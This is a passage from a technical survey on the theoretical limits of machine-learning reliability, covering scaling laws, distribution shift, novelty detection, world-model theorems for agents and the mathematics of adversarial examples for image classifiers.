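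In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply that large models still scale poorly when a floor is included. They write the loss as p + (1 − p)/N^(1/3), where N is the amount of resources and p is the floor as a share of the loss at N = 1. The floor is larger than the removable part once N exceeds ((1 − p)/p)³, which is only 729 for p = 0.1. Beyond that point the total loss falls very slowly, even though the removable part has an exponent of 1/3. The calculation is correct, but it supports the critics, because the slow fall comes from the floor making up most of the remaining loss. None of these fits measures how quickly wrong answers become rarer, which is the relevant quantity for reliability.

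There is less direct evidence on reliability. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) applied four uncertainty measures to language models of different sizes and found that larger models tend to be less uncertain in their outputs. The paper infers that they are also better calibrated, but lower uncertainty does not show this, because a model can become more confident without being right more often.

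Succi and colleagues give a plausible explanation for small exponents, taken from earlier work by Sharma and Kaplan. Suppose the data vary in k independent directions. If N cells fill this space evenly, each has a side proportional to N^(−1/k). Approximating a smooth function linearly within each cell gives an error proportional to the side squared, so the squared error is proportional to N^(−4/k). The exponent is therefore 4/k, which is 0.1 for 40 directions and 0.04 for 100. The derivation assumes that the function is smooth but has no other structure to exploit. Majumdar proposes a theory in which the exponents depend on the mixture of tasks, in particular on how quickly the correlations shared by the tasks fall off and how much of the useful signal lies in the strongest ones. On either account, changing the data or the learning method can change the exponent.

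Choosing the examples instead of drawing them at random can reduce how many are needed. Suppose the correct answer is no for numbers below some threshold between 0 and 1, and yes for numbers above it. Locating the threshold to within a millionth takes about a million random examples. An engineer who can choose the examples needs only 20, testing 0.5 first and then repeatedly testing the middle of whichever half contains the threshold. But this method works only if there is a single threshold, because 20 tests would almost certainly miss a narrow range elsewhere in which the answer is different.

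In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) recommends this kind of deliberate collection over gathering whatever data exist. In one of his proposals, engineers search between neighbouring training examples for the point where a network's output departs most from a straight line. They obtain the right answer at that point, retrain the network and repeat the search until they find no more such regions. For driving, he would interpolate between descriptions of traffic scenes instead of between images, and he also draws new training cases from simulated failures. He warns that existing search methods may not scale to large networks. Coveney and Succi's arithmetic does not apply to data chosen this way, because it uses exponents measured on text collected in bulk. Targeted collection can still reach only situations that an engineer can imagine or a search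 can find.

Synthetic data, which a model or a simulator generates, are easy to produce in bulk. Coveney and Succi warn that models trained on them accumulate errors because they lose the rare cases. Suppose a model has learned the recorded frequencies of the traffic scenes perfectly and generates a million new scenes. Each kind that occurred once in the original data has about a 37% chance of being absent from the new set, so roughly 740 of the 2,000 rare kinds are lost. A second model trained only on the new set cannot recover them. Keeping the original records in the training set prevents this loss but does not add kinds that were never recorded. Synthetic data can add information if something outside the model checks them, such as a physics simulator or a program that verifies proofs.

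A model can also use more computing at run time, for instance by making many attempts at a problem. If a single attempt succeeds with probability s, all of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^k. For s = 10%, 50 attempts reduce the failure rate to about 0.5%, whereas for s = 0.1% they leave it at 95%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) investigates why the average failure rate over many problems follows a power law although the rate on each problem falls exponentially. This can happen, for example, if s is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems. The average failure rate is then 1/(k + 1), which falls as a power law because the hardest problems come to dominate the average. With an exponent of about 1, doubling the attempts roughly halves the failures, a much larger improvement than doubling the training text gives. But this requires a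 way to recognise a correct attempt, such as a test suite for a program. Nothing comparable exists for a medical prognosis.

Coveney and Succi exclude reasoning models from their analysis and describe reasoning and tool use as productive steps, because other components can then evaluate what the language model proposes. Their argument is therefore strong against trying to reach high reliability by adding more text and parameters of the same kind. It does not show that systems that also choose their data and check their answers cannot be highly reliable.

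### Accurate networks that no algorithm can compute

The limits described so far come from having too few examples. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove a limit that remains even with unlimited examples. They study problems such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), in which a scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. The measurements are y = Ax + noise, where x is the image and A is a known matrix. Many images fit the same measurements, so a standard method selects one by minimising a formula that favours images with few non-zero coefficients. For each problem they study, there is a neural network that gives the right answer. The difficulty is that the entries of A can be irrational numbers, such as cosines, which a computer can approximate to any required precision but cannot represent exactly.

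A small example is the problem of minimizing |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + a·x₂ = 1. The answer is (1, 0) if a is slightly below 1 and close to (0, 1) if a is slightly above 1. If a is exactly 1, an algorithm that reads it rounded to more and more digits gets only 1.000…, and it must stop somewhere and return an answer. It would return the same answer for values slightly above or below 1 that round to the same digits. Since the correct answers for those values are about 1.4 apart, the output is off by at least about 0.7 for one of them. A correct network exists for every value of a, but no algorithm can reliably find it from approximations. If the right-hand side is 0.001 instead of 1, the two answers differ only from the third decimal place on, and a less precise answer is easy to compute.

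The theorem has the same pattern. For any whole numbers K and L, with K above 2, there are classes of problems in which no training algorithm, even a randomised one, can produce a network accurate to K digits with probability above 1/2. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough. Reaching K − 2 digits takes at most L examples. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the preprint of the same work, reports experiments in which two types of network stopped gaining accuracy at the predicted digit.

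The theorem applies only to specially constructed classes of these imaging-type problems, not to every scan or to learned models in general. The preprint also gives a condition under which the barrier disappears. Roughly, plausible images that differ greatly must not produce almost the same measurements. If they did, a network that recovered both correctly would be unstable, because a tiny change in the input would switch its output from one image to the other. When the condition holds, an algorithm can compute networks that are stable and accurate. Their error falls exponentially as layers are added, down to a level set by the noise and by how well the image fits the model. Suitable sampling patterns for MRI-type measurements satisfy the condition with high probability, and engineers can choose the sampling pattern. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) also interprets the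 result as a proof that algorithms can compute such networks under some conditions but not others.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related result for classifiers, assuming a fixed architecture. Under that assumption, training produces inaccurate or unstable networks for many simple problems, even though accurate and stable ones exist. The University of Cambridge announced the imaging result under the title *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI*, which is much broader than the theorem. The theorem does not cover language models or driving systems.

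Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a network that always returns a blank image is perfectly stable. The preprint describes a less extreme case, a fairly stable network trained on pictures made of ellipses. When the researchers added a kind of detail absent from those pictures, which in a medical scan could be a tumour, the network removed it almost completely.

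## Environments that keep producing new situations

The Bayes error and the missing mass both apply to future cases that come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Some critics of deep learning argue that learned models are bound to fail because no such distribution exists outside the laboratory. They assume that the world has no fixed list of situations, that any data set covers only a finite part of them, and that learned models can only interpolate, meaning that they fill the gaps between their training examples. If all three assumptions are true, a model must fail on whatever lies outside its data.

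### The open-world argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known case for this view in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Tsimenidis (2020) makes a stricter version of the argument in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a commentary on that essay. He argues that in an open-ended system, more training data only widen the range in which a network interpolates, and an infinite space of problems remains outside that range. Dividing the task among several networks does not help in a field like economic policy, where every factor depends on further factors without end. Tsimenidis allows exceptions for very simple or periodic functions, and for environments that are both finite and fairly static.

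Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* summarizes a 2018 paper by David Woods, a researcher in resilience engineering. According to the summary, Woods assumes only that resources are always finite and that change never stops, and concludes that surprises will always keep occurring. Designers cannot foresee every change, and they lack the time and staff to prepare for all the changes they do foresee. This reasoning applies equally to hand-written programs and learned models, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

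The first premise is hard to dispute for public roads. Dietterich gives the example of the OneWheel, an electric board that balances on a single wheel. No driving data from before its invention could include one. But the premise leaves open how often new situations occur, and a finite model can sometimes handle infinitely many of them. A short program, for example, can correctly add any pair of whole numbers. The second premise is true of every data set, but a car that brakes for any object in its path will brake for a OneWheel even if its data never included one. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

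### Whether learned models only interpolate

A common definition of interpolation uses the convex hull of the training examples. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates if the new input lies inside the hull and extrapolates if it lies outside.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that image classifiers almost always extrapolate by this definition. If points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples. For d = 100 that is 11 trillion, and even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions. It takes this many examples because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The outer 5% of the radius contains 10% of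 the area of a disc, but 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

The problem remains when images are described by the features a network learns. Balestriero and colleagues used a network that describes each image by 512 numbers. With 10 of these numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 only 1% did. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test examples share a distribution. Networks still classify test images outside the hull well, so leaving the hull does not by itself cause failure.

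Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the high dimension is only apparent. The experiments took networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 and compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to between 2 and 16. Four to eight numbers preserved the original accuracy, and in this smaller space most test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can produce such a result artificially. For example, each corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but common methods for drawing the corners in two dimensions make many appear to lie inside it. The preserved accuracy only partly answers this warning, because it shows that the compressed numbers kept what the classifier needed, but they may not have kept the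 shape of the data.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples in the learned space predicted accuracy better than membership of the hull did, and that the effect was stronger in better networks. This supports a weaker version of the third premise, in which accuracy tends to fall with distance from the training data. That distance depends on the representation, which engineers can change. The conclusion also weakens to say that a model has no guarantee outside its training data, though it need not fail there. Several theorems show which guarantees are possible, depending on what has changed.

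### Three kinds of change

The mildest change affects only how often each input occurs. Suppose a driver-assistance system has an error rate of 1% on dry roads and 10% in rain. If rain makes up 2% of the test data, the measured error rate is 1.18%. In a region where it rains 40% of the time, the error rate is 4.6%, although the right answer for each image hasn't changed. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. Engineers who measured the two rates separately can predict the 4.6% before selling cars there.

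A second kind of change alters the right answer for the same input. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids this unless a sign permits it. A model that learned the rule elsewhere can give the wrong answer in New York, even for an image identical to one in its training data. The model cannot detect the change from New York images unless someone labels them with the correct answers or the model learns its location.

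The OneWheel is an example of the third kind, a completely new input. Reweighting the old data cannot help, because those data contain no OneWheels.

### Adapting to a new domain

Labels from the new environment are often expensive, while unlabelled inputs are nearly free, since every car in use records them. Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), proved how far unlabelled inputs can help. For any function f in the designers' family,

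R_new(f) ≤ R_old(f) + D + λ.

Here R_old(f) and R_new(f) are the error rates of f in the old and new environments. D measures how much the inputs differ between the two environments by the largest change in how often two members of the family disagree. The term λ is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single member achieves.

Let g be the member that achieves λ. In the new environment, f can be wrong only where g is wrong or where f and g disagree. They disagree at most D more often there than in the old environment. In the old environment, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts proves the bound.

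Engineers can estimate R_old(f) from old labels and D from unlabelled inputs. But λ depends on labels from the new environment, which they don't have, so they have to make an assumption about it. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), by Ben-David and colleagues, proves that every algorithm needs an assumption of this kind.

In a small example, the old inputs are the even thousandths between 0 and 1 (0.002, 0.004 and so on), and the right answer for each is yes. The new inputs are the odd thousandths. Each rule in the family answers yes up to some threshold and no above it. Because the two sets of inputs alternate, D is only about 0.002. No input occurs in both environments, so the right answer for a given input never changes. Yet the right answers for the odd thousandths could be all yes or all no, and the learner has the same data in both cases, so in at least one case it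 gets at least half of the new inputs wrong. In the "all no" case λ is 1, because no threshold works in both environments.

The same paper shows that a small λ is not enough either if the inputs differ too much. A rule that works both by day and at night may exist in the family, but a learner cannot identify it from daytime data if many other rules work equally well by day.

### Models that agree in testing and diverge in use

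Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues call this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the test sample but behave differently elsewhere. In the factory with the siren and the warning light, for example, one model may rely on the siren and another on the light. Both have perfect test scores, but their predictions differ when one of the devices breaks.

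In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network 50 times, changing only the random starting values. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracies was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and more than 2 points on heavily pixelated versions. The team found similar differences in medical models, for example when a classifier of eye photographs was given images from an unfamiliar type of camera. However, all 50 networks did much worse on the pixelated images, so the choice among equally good models explains only part of the failure.

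The experiment shows that engineers can't use a test sample from the old environment to choose a model for the new one. They can choose one using extra tests if someone thinks of the relevant change beforehand. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such stress tests.

### What abstention and unlabelled inputs buy

Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a model can have a guarantee even under an arbitrary change of inputs if it may decline to answer. Their algorithm needs labelled examples from the old environment and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new one. It fits a model to the labelled examples, then searches the same family for a second model that agrees with the first on those examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. The algorithm abstains on the inputs where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds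 no such model.

The true rule is a possible rival because it agrees with h on the training examples. Once the search ends, the true rule can therefore disagree with h on only a few of the remaining inputs, so h is nearly always right on them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error rate on the batch and the abstention rate on ordinary inputs are both at most on the order of √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples in each set.

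The narrow interval from 0.5 to 0.500001 shows why the algorithm needs both abstention and the batch. Suppose 100,000 training numbers are all labelled no, and the answer may be yes inside one unknown interval. That interval could lie in any gap between the training numbers. Without a batch, the learner would have to abstain almost everywhere to be safe against every change of inputs. With the batch, it abstains only if many of the new inputs fall in one gap. If they are spread out like the training numbers, few of them can be in the hidden interval.

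The guarantee covers inputs chosen by an opponent, but it assumes that the true rule belongs to the family, that the labels are correct, and that the right answer for a given input has not changed. Because of that last assumption, the system would not detect the New York rule for red lights. The guarantee also allows the system to abstain often after a large change. If 40% of the new inputs come from conditions absent from the training data, the system may abstain on that entire 40%. The search for rival rules can take too long for some families, and the method needs a batch of inputs, which a car cannot collect before it reacts to an obstacle.

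*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), by Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan, replaces case-by-case abstention with one decision about the whole batch. The algorithm tests the unlabelled inputs, for instance by comparing their averages and correlations with those of the training distribution. If the batch passes, the model has a low error rate on it with high probability. The test must pass a batch that comes from the training distribution, but it may reject any other, including one on which the model would have worked well. In exchange, the algorithm runs fast for some basic families of models, such as rules with a flat boundary between yes and no. The main results require the training inputs to follow a simple distribution, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian, and camera images do not follow one.

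### Theorems on detecting novel inputs

Recognizing a single novel input when it arrives is harder, because the training data contain no novel examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study a detector that is trained only on known inputs and then used where an unknown fraction α of inputs is novel. They call detection learnable if, with enough training data, the detector comes as close as desired to the best rule in its family for every value of α.

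For this to be possible, a linear condition must hold:

best combined error = (1 − α) · (best error on known inputs) + α · (best error on novel inputs).

The best rule may differ for each kind of input on the right-hand side, but the left-hand side must use one rule for both. The condition therefore requires one rule to be the best, or nearly the best, for both kinds.

The condition fails if known and novel inputs overlap. Suppose 10% of known objects and 50% of novel ones produce the same dark blur, while all other objects are easy to tell apart. Always answering "known" makes no errors on known inputs, and always answering "novel" makes none on novel inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is not zero, because any answer to a blur is sometimes wrong.

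| Share of novel inputs | Error if blurs count as known | Error if blurs count as novel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 15% | 7% |

The better answer changes when α passes one in six. The detector cannot learn α from data that contain only known inputs, so it may pick the worse answer no matter how much of that data it has. The overlap alone causes a Bayes error of 5% or 7%, and picking the worse answer because α is unknown can add another 4 or 8 percentage points. Examples from actual use could reveal α and remove this added error, but only a better sensor could reduce the Bayes error.

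Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the novel inputs can be anything else, the model family has a finite VC dimension, and the family can accept infinitely many inputs as known. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of digital images of a given size is finite, because each pixel has a finite number of values. But there are about 10^7,400 possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so this result gives little practical assurance.

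More useful guarantees require assumptions about where novelty can occur. One such assumption is that known and novel inputs together fill the whole input space with a density that never gets too low or too high. Any region without known inputs must then contain novel ones. If the family of rules also includes one that makes no errors and the family is not too rich, detection is learnable. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector works everywhere, and they leave open the case of novel inputs that closely resemble known ones.

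*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) separates two versions of the guarantee. In the uniform version, engineers can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance. In the non-uniform version, a finite number is always enough, but that number depends on the unknown distribution. The table gives the paper's results.

| Assumption about known and novel inputs | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
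|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| Separated by more than a known distance | yes | only if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | yes | only if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the known inputs form a convex region | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the known inputs have a density | yes | no |

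The result in the first row refutes a conjecture that Fang and colleagues made in an earlier paper. If the known inputs are all numbers between 0 and 1 except one, and the missing number is the only novel input, no finite sample reveals which number is missing. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a fraction α of the inputs is novel, no detector can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in all situations without overlap. For α = 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

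In the second row, a simple detector works. It accepts an input only if the input lies within the known separating distance of some training example. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the known region. But if the region is ten times as wide as the separating distance, filling it takes very roughly 10^8 examples in 8 dimensions and 10^128 in 128. The method is therefore practical only with a representation that has few dimensions and still keeps novel inputs away from known ones.

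### Novel images among known ones

Learned representations often fail to separate novel inputs from known ones. Dietterich reports an experiment from his 2022 work with Guyer in which a network learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the other four served as novel classes. The network represents each image as a point in a 384-dimensional space before classifying it. Training had moved images of the six known classes away from the centre of this space into separate clusters. Most novel images stayed near the centre, and others landed inside the known clusters. A detector that flags points far from all others would miss both groups.

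A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and a novel object has fewer of these features. In one experiment, known images strongly activated about ten features on average and novel images about six. A detector can use this difference, but it measures the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. It may therefore flag a half-hidden car as novel and miss a OneWheel next to a clearly visible car.

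The model's confidence is unreliable for the same reason. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of methods for open worlds, points out that a model need not be uncertain about unknown inputs. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it a "familiarity trap" when a model confidently mistakes a novel class for a similar known one.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, images of a novel class can have clearly different pixels from the known images, yet the network can represent them with similar sets of 384 numbers. This overlap is a reducible limit because it comes from the training task, and other features could separate the images. The limit would be irreducible if two objects produced the same blur, since no features could then separate them.

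Large pretrained models reduce this overlap because they learn their features from much broader data. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, which is 50% for guessing. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan raised it from 85% to 96% on a hard test, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whose roughly 21,000 categories include animals and vehicles of the kinds in CIFAR-10. The "novel" objects were therefore new to the final classifier but not to the features it used. The result is good evidence that broad pretraining leaves fewer things unfamiliar, but weaker evidence that it helps detect objects nobody has photographed.

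Dietterich expects a model trained on all available images to have the features to tell an object like the OneWheel apart from everything known, even though the object would still be novel to the model. He credits these models with major improvements in detecting anomalies, but adds that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when novelty is rare. A detector with an AUROC of 96% might flag 88% of novel scenes and 10% of known ones. If one scene in 500 is novel, 10,000 scenes contain 20 novel ones, and the detector would flag about 18 of them along with 998 known scenes. A car that stopped at every alarm would stop unnecessarily about 55 times for every novel scene it detected. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm, since slowing down slightly is much less disruptive than an emergency stop.

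### What broad competence requires

A system that pursues goals over many steps faces a further limit, because it has to foresee the effects of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that no such system can be broadly competent without having learned how its environment works. They consider an agent that receives a goal made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an algorithm can recover an estimate of P with an error of at most

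√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The algorithm repeatedly gives the agent a choice between two goals and observes which one it pursues. Each choice indicates which goal is more likely to succeed, and many choices narrow down P. An agent that pursues only immediate goals (n = 1) need not contain such a model.

For an agent with δ = 10% and n = 51, the error is at most 0.11 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.001, the bound is 0.007, seven times P, so the agent may know nothing about that event. The bound falls to 0.001 only for goals with about 2,200 sub-goals. By this theorem, an agent can be competent at fairly long tasks and still be ignorant of rare events, which may be the dangerous ones.

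Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent must have learned what causes what if it can cope with a wide enough range of shifts. In the factory, while the siren and the light both work, the agent only needs to predict that they go on together. To predict what happens when one breaks, it must know which one makes the workers leave.

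Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. The world's openness and complexity, along with limited data, restrict how accurate such a model can be. If so, agents can have performance guarantees only in domains that people can feasibly model. In other domains, an agent must keep learning while it operates, and it can learn only as fast as it interacts with its surroundings.

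The inference is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it for open worlds. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely and whose probabilities never change, which excludes new situations. The paper predicts stronger constraints in realistic environments but does not prove this. The limit also applies to a guarantee for every goal. In the paper's experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals of each length, yet the average failure rate could be low.

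## Inputs chosen by an attacker

An agent with a low average failure rate can still fail completely at some goals. This does little harm unless someone singles those goals out, as an attacker does. An attacker needs to find only one input that produces a wrong answer, however rarely such inputs occur in ordinary use.

Attackers usually cannot submit anything they like. For example, they may have to change a photograph so little that nobody notices. Researchers therefore set a limit ε on how far an input x may move. An altered input is an adversarial example if it lies within ε of x and has the same right answer as x, but makes the model give a different answer. The robust error rate is the probability that the model gets a randomly drawn input wrong or that the input has an adversarial example. For images, the usual limit lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

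The robust error rate can be far higher than the ordinary one. The toy classifier errs only between 0.5 and 0.500001, so its ordinary error rate is one in a million. If all numbers have the same right answer and an attacker can move any number by up to 0.01, the attacker can move every number between 0.49 and 0.510001 into the faulty interval. The robust error rate is then about 2%, which is 20,000 times the ordinary rate. Each input in this example is a single number, but a small colour image gives an attacker thousands of numbers to change.

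### Why most points can lie near an error

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, wherever the poles are placed. On a globe, the southern hemisphere and everything within a tenth of a radius of it (about 640 kilometres on the Earth) cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, the same region covers at least 99.6%. This is because the squares of a point's 1,001 coordinates must add up to 1 on a sphere of radius 1, so each coordinate, including its height above or below the equator, is typically only about 0.03.

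No other shape does better than the half-sphere. By a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, of all regions that cover half of a sphere, the half-sphere grows least when one adds everything within ε of it. Now take any classifier, and a class that it assigns to at most half of the sphere. All other answers together cover at least half, so nearly every point lies within ε of one of them. For a random member of the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that a change of at most ε switches the answer is at least

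1 − 0.63 · V · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Here n is the number of dimensions, and V is the highest density of the class divided by the density of evenly spread data. The formula does not depend on how the classifier is designed or trained.

The theorem is less alarming than it looks, because it also applies to moves that change the correct answer. Suppose a classifier must tell whether a point lies in the north or the south. Nearly every northern point in 1,001 dimensions is within 0.1 of the south, so a small move can change the correct answer, and a perfect classifier's answer changes with it.

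Gilmer, Metz and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) by counting only real mistakes. They trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. Moving a point along its own sphere cannot change the right answer. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet when the researchers searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

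They also prove that, for every model on this task, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the model's error rate. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the maximum average distance.

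A model avoids this limit only if its error rate is exactly zero. A simpler network, whose form suited the task, learned a perfect boundary from an unlimited supply of examples and had no adversarial examples. When the same network was trained on a million examples, it had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was about 10^−20, which is too low for any test to detect by random sampling.

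### Spread-out and concentrated data

Both results require data that are spread out. In the example with 1,001 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the formula by Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee once V exceeds about 240, which can happen if the class occupies only 1/240 of the sphere. Photographs are far more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

For images, Shafahi and colleagues replace the sphere with a cube, in which every colour value lies between 0 and 1. The guaranteed probability becomes

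1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class compared with evenly spread data, and ε is the total length of the change. Suppose that in a CIFAR-10 image, the rest of the picture confines each of the 3,072 numbers to a tenth of its range. U is then about 10^3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 34. Two images of pure random noise are only about 23 apart, so a change of that size could replace the whole picture. If the limit applies to each colour value separately, as in the usual benchmark, this formula guarantees nothing even for evenly spread data. Shafahi and colleagues note this weakness and show that a better proof could not do much to repair it.

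They also show that a large number of dimensions does not cause the problem by itself. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of four identical pixels gives the image four times as many dimensions. The change needed to fool every possible classifier doubles in length, but so does the length of the image, so the attacker gains nothing. In an experiment, CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072 numbers were much easier to attack than enlarged digits of 3,136 pixels. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes the data less concentrated.

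Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their limit carries over to handwritten digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. But they constructed an artificial set of errors containing 1% of the digits, at an average distance of about 6.6. The geometry of the data therefore allows a model to be much more robust than that network without being more accurate.

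*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) relates the existence of a robust classifier to how concentrated the data are. It assumes that the data lie at least ε from the edge of the space of possible inputs. In high dimensions, the points that a classifier gives one answer and that lie at least ε from both the edge and any different answer occupy very little volume. If the space is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and ε is 0.01, they occupy at most 4 parts in 10^14 of the ball. A robust classifier must have nearly all members of at least one class among these points, so that class must be concentrated in a tiny part of the space. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as evidence that natural images are concentrated in this way. This inference is weaker than it looks, because in this example the assumption about the edge alone confines the data to that small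 volume.

Concentration alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore add the condition that the classes hardly overlap even after each region is widened by 2ε. A robust classifier then exists, which gives each region's label to every input within ε of that region. This result is consistent with the two earlier theorems, which concern spread-out data, but it means that adversarial examples are not inevitable in general. The proof gives no general method for finding the classifier, and nobody knows the true distribution of photographs well enough to check the condition directly.

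Another defence is to have the model abstain on inputs that are not near familiar examples, which leaves most of the space unlabelled. But Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can then push ordinary images into the region where the model abstains. The attack no longer produces a wrong label, but it can still put the system out of service.

### Learning to be robust can take more data

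Even where a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more examples than finding an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple task with two classes. Each input consists of d numbers. Each number averages +1 or −1, depending on its position and the class, but random noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4) nearly hides this average.

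Suppose d is 10,000 and the noise is 5. A learner can use a single labelled example as a template, multiply each number in a new input by the matching number in the template, and add up the products. The 10,000 faint signals add up to about 10,000, while the noise in the sum is only about 2,600, so the learner errs less than once in 10,000 cases. An attacker who may shift every number by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise, can reduce the sum by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of the template's entries. Those entries are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,000, so the attack can reduce the sum by about 10,000, which cancels the entire signal.

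Averaging 25 examples makes the template much less noisy, so the same attack removes only about 30% of the signal and the classifier easily withstands it. In general, the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so this method needs on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learner's robust error rate is close to 50%, although one example is enough for high ordinary accuracy.

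This requirement also depends on the data. In the paper's second task, every number is exactly +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each number to the nearer value undoes any small shift, so one example is again enough. A linear classifier without the rounding step would still need many more. Handwritten digits are similar because most of their pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step made networks much more robust on them.

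Photographs have no such shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on altered CIFAR-10 images, which is called adversarial training. The network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. It withstood attacks on practically all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images. This gap suggests that the network had too little training data, though it does not show how much more would be enough.

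### Robustness on a standard benchmark

Since 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard has ranked image classifiers by their accuracy after a fixed set of automated attacks. The table shows its results for CIFAR-10 when attacks can change each colour value by at most 8.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
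| Best model in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best model in April 2026, published in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

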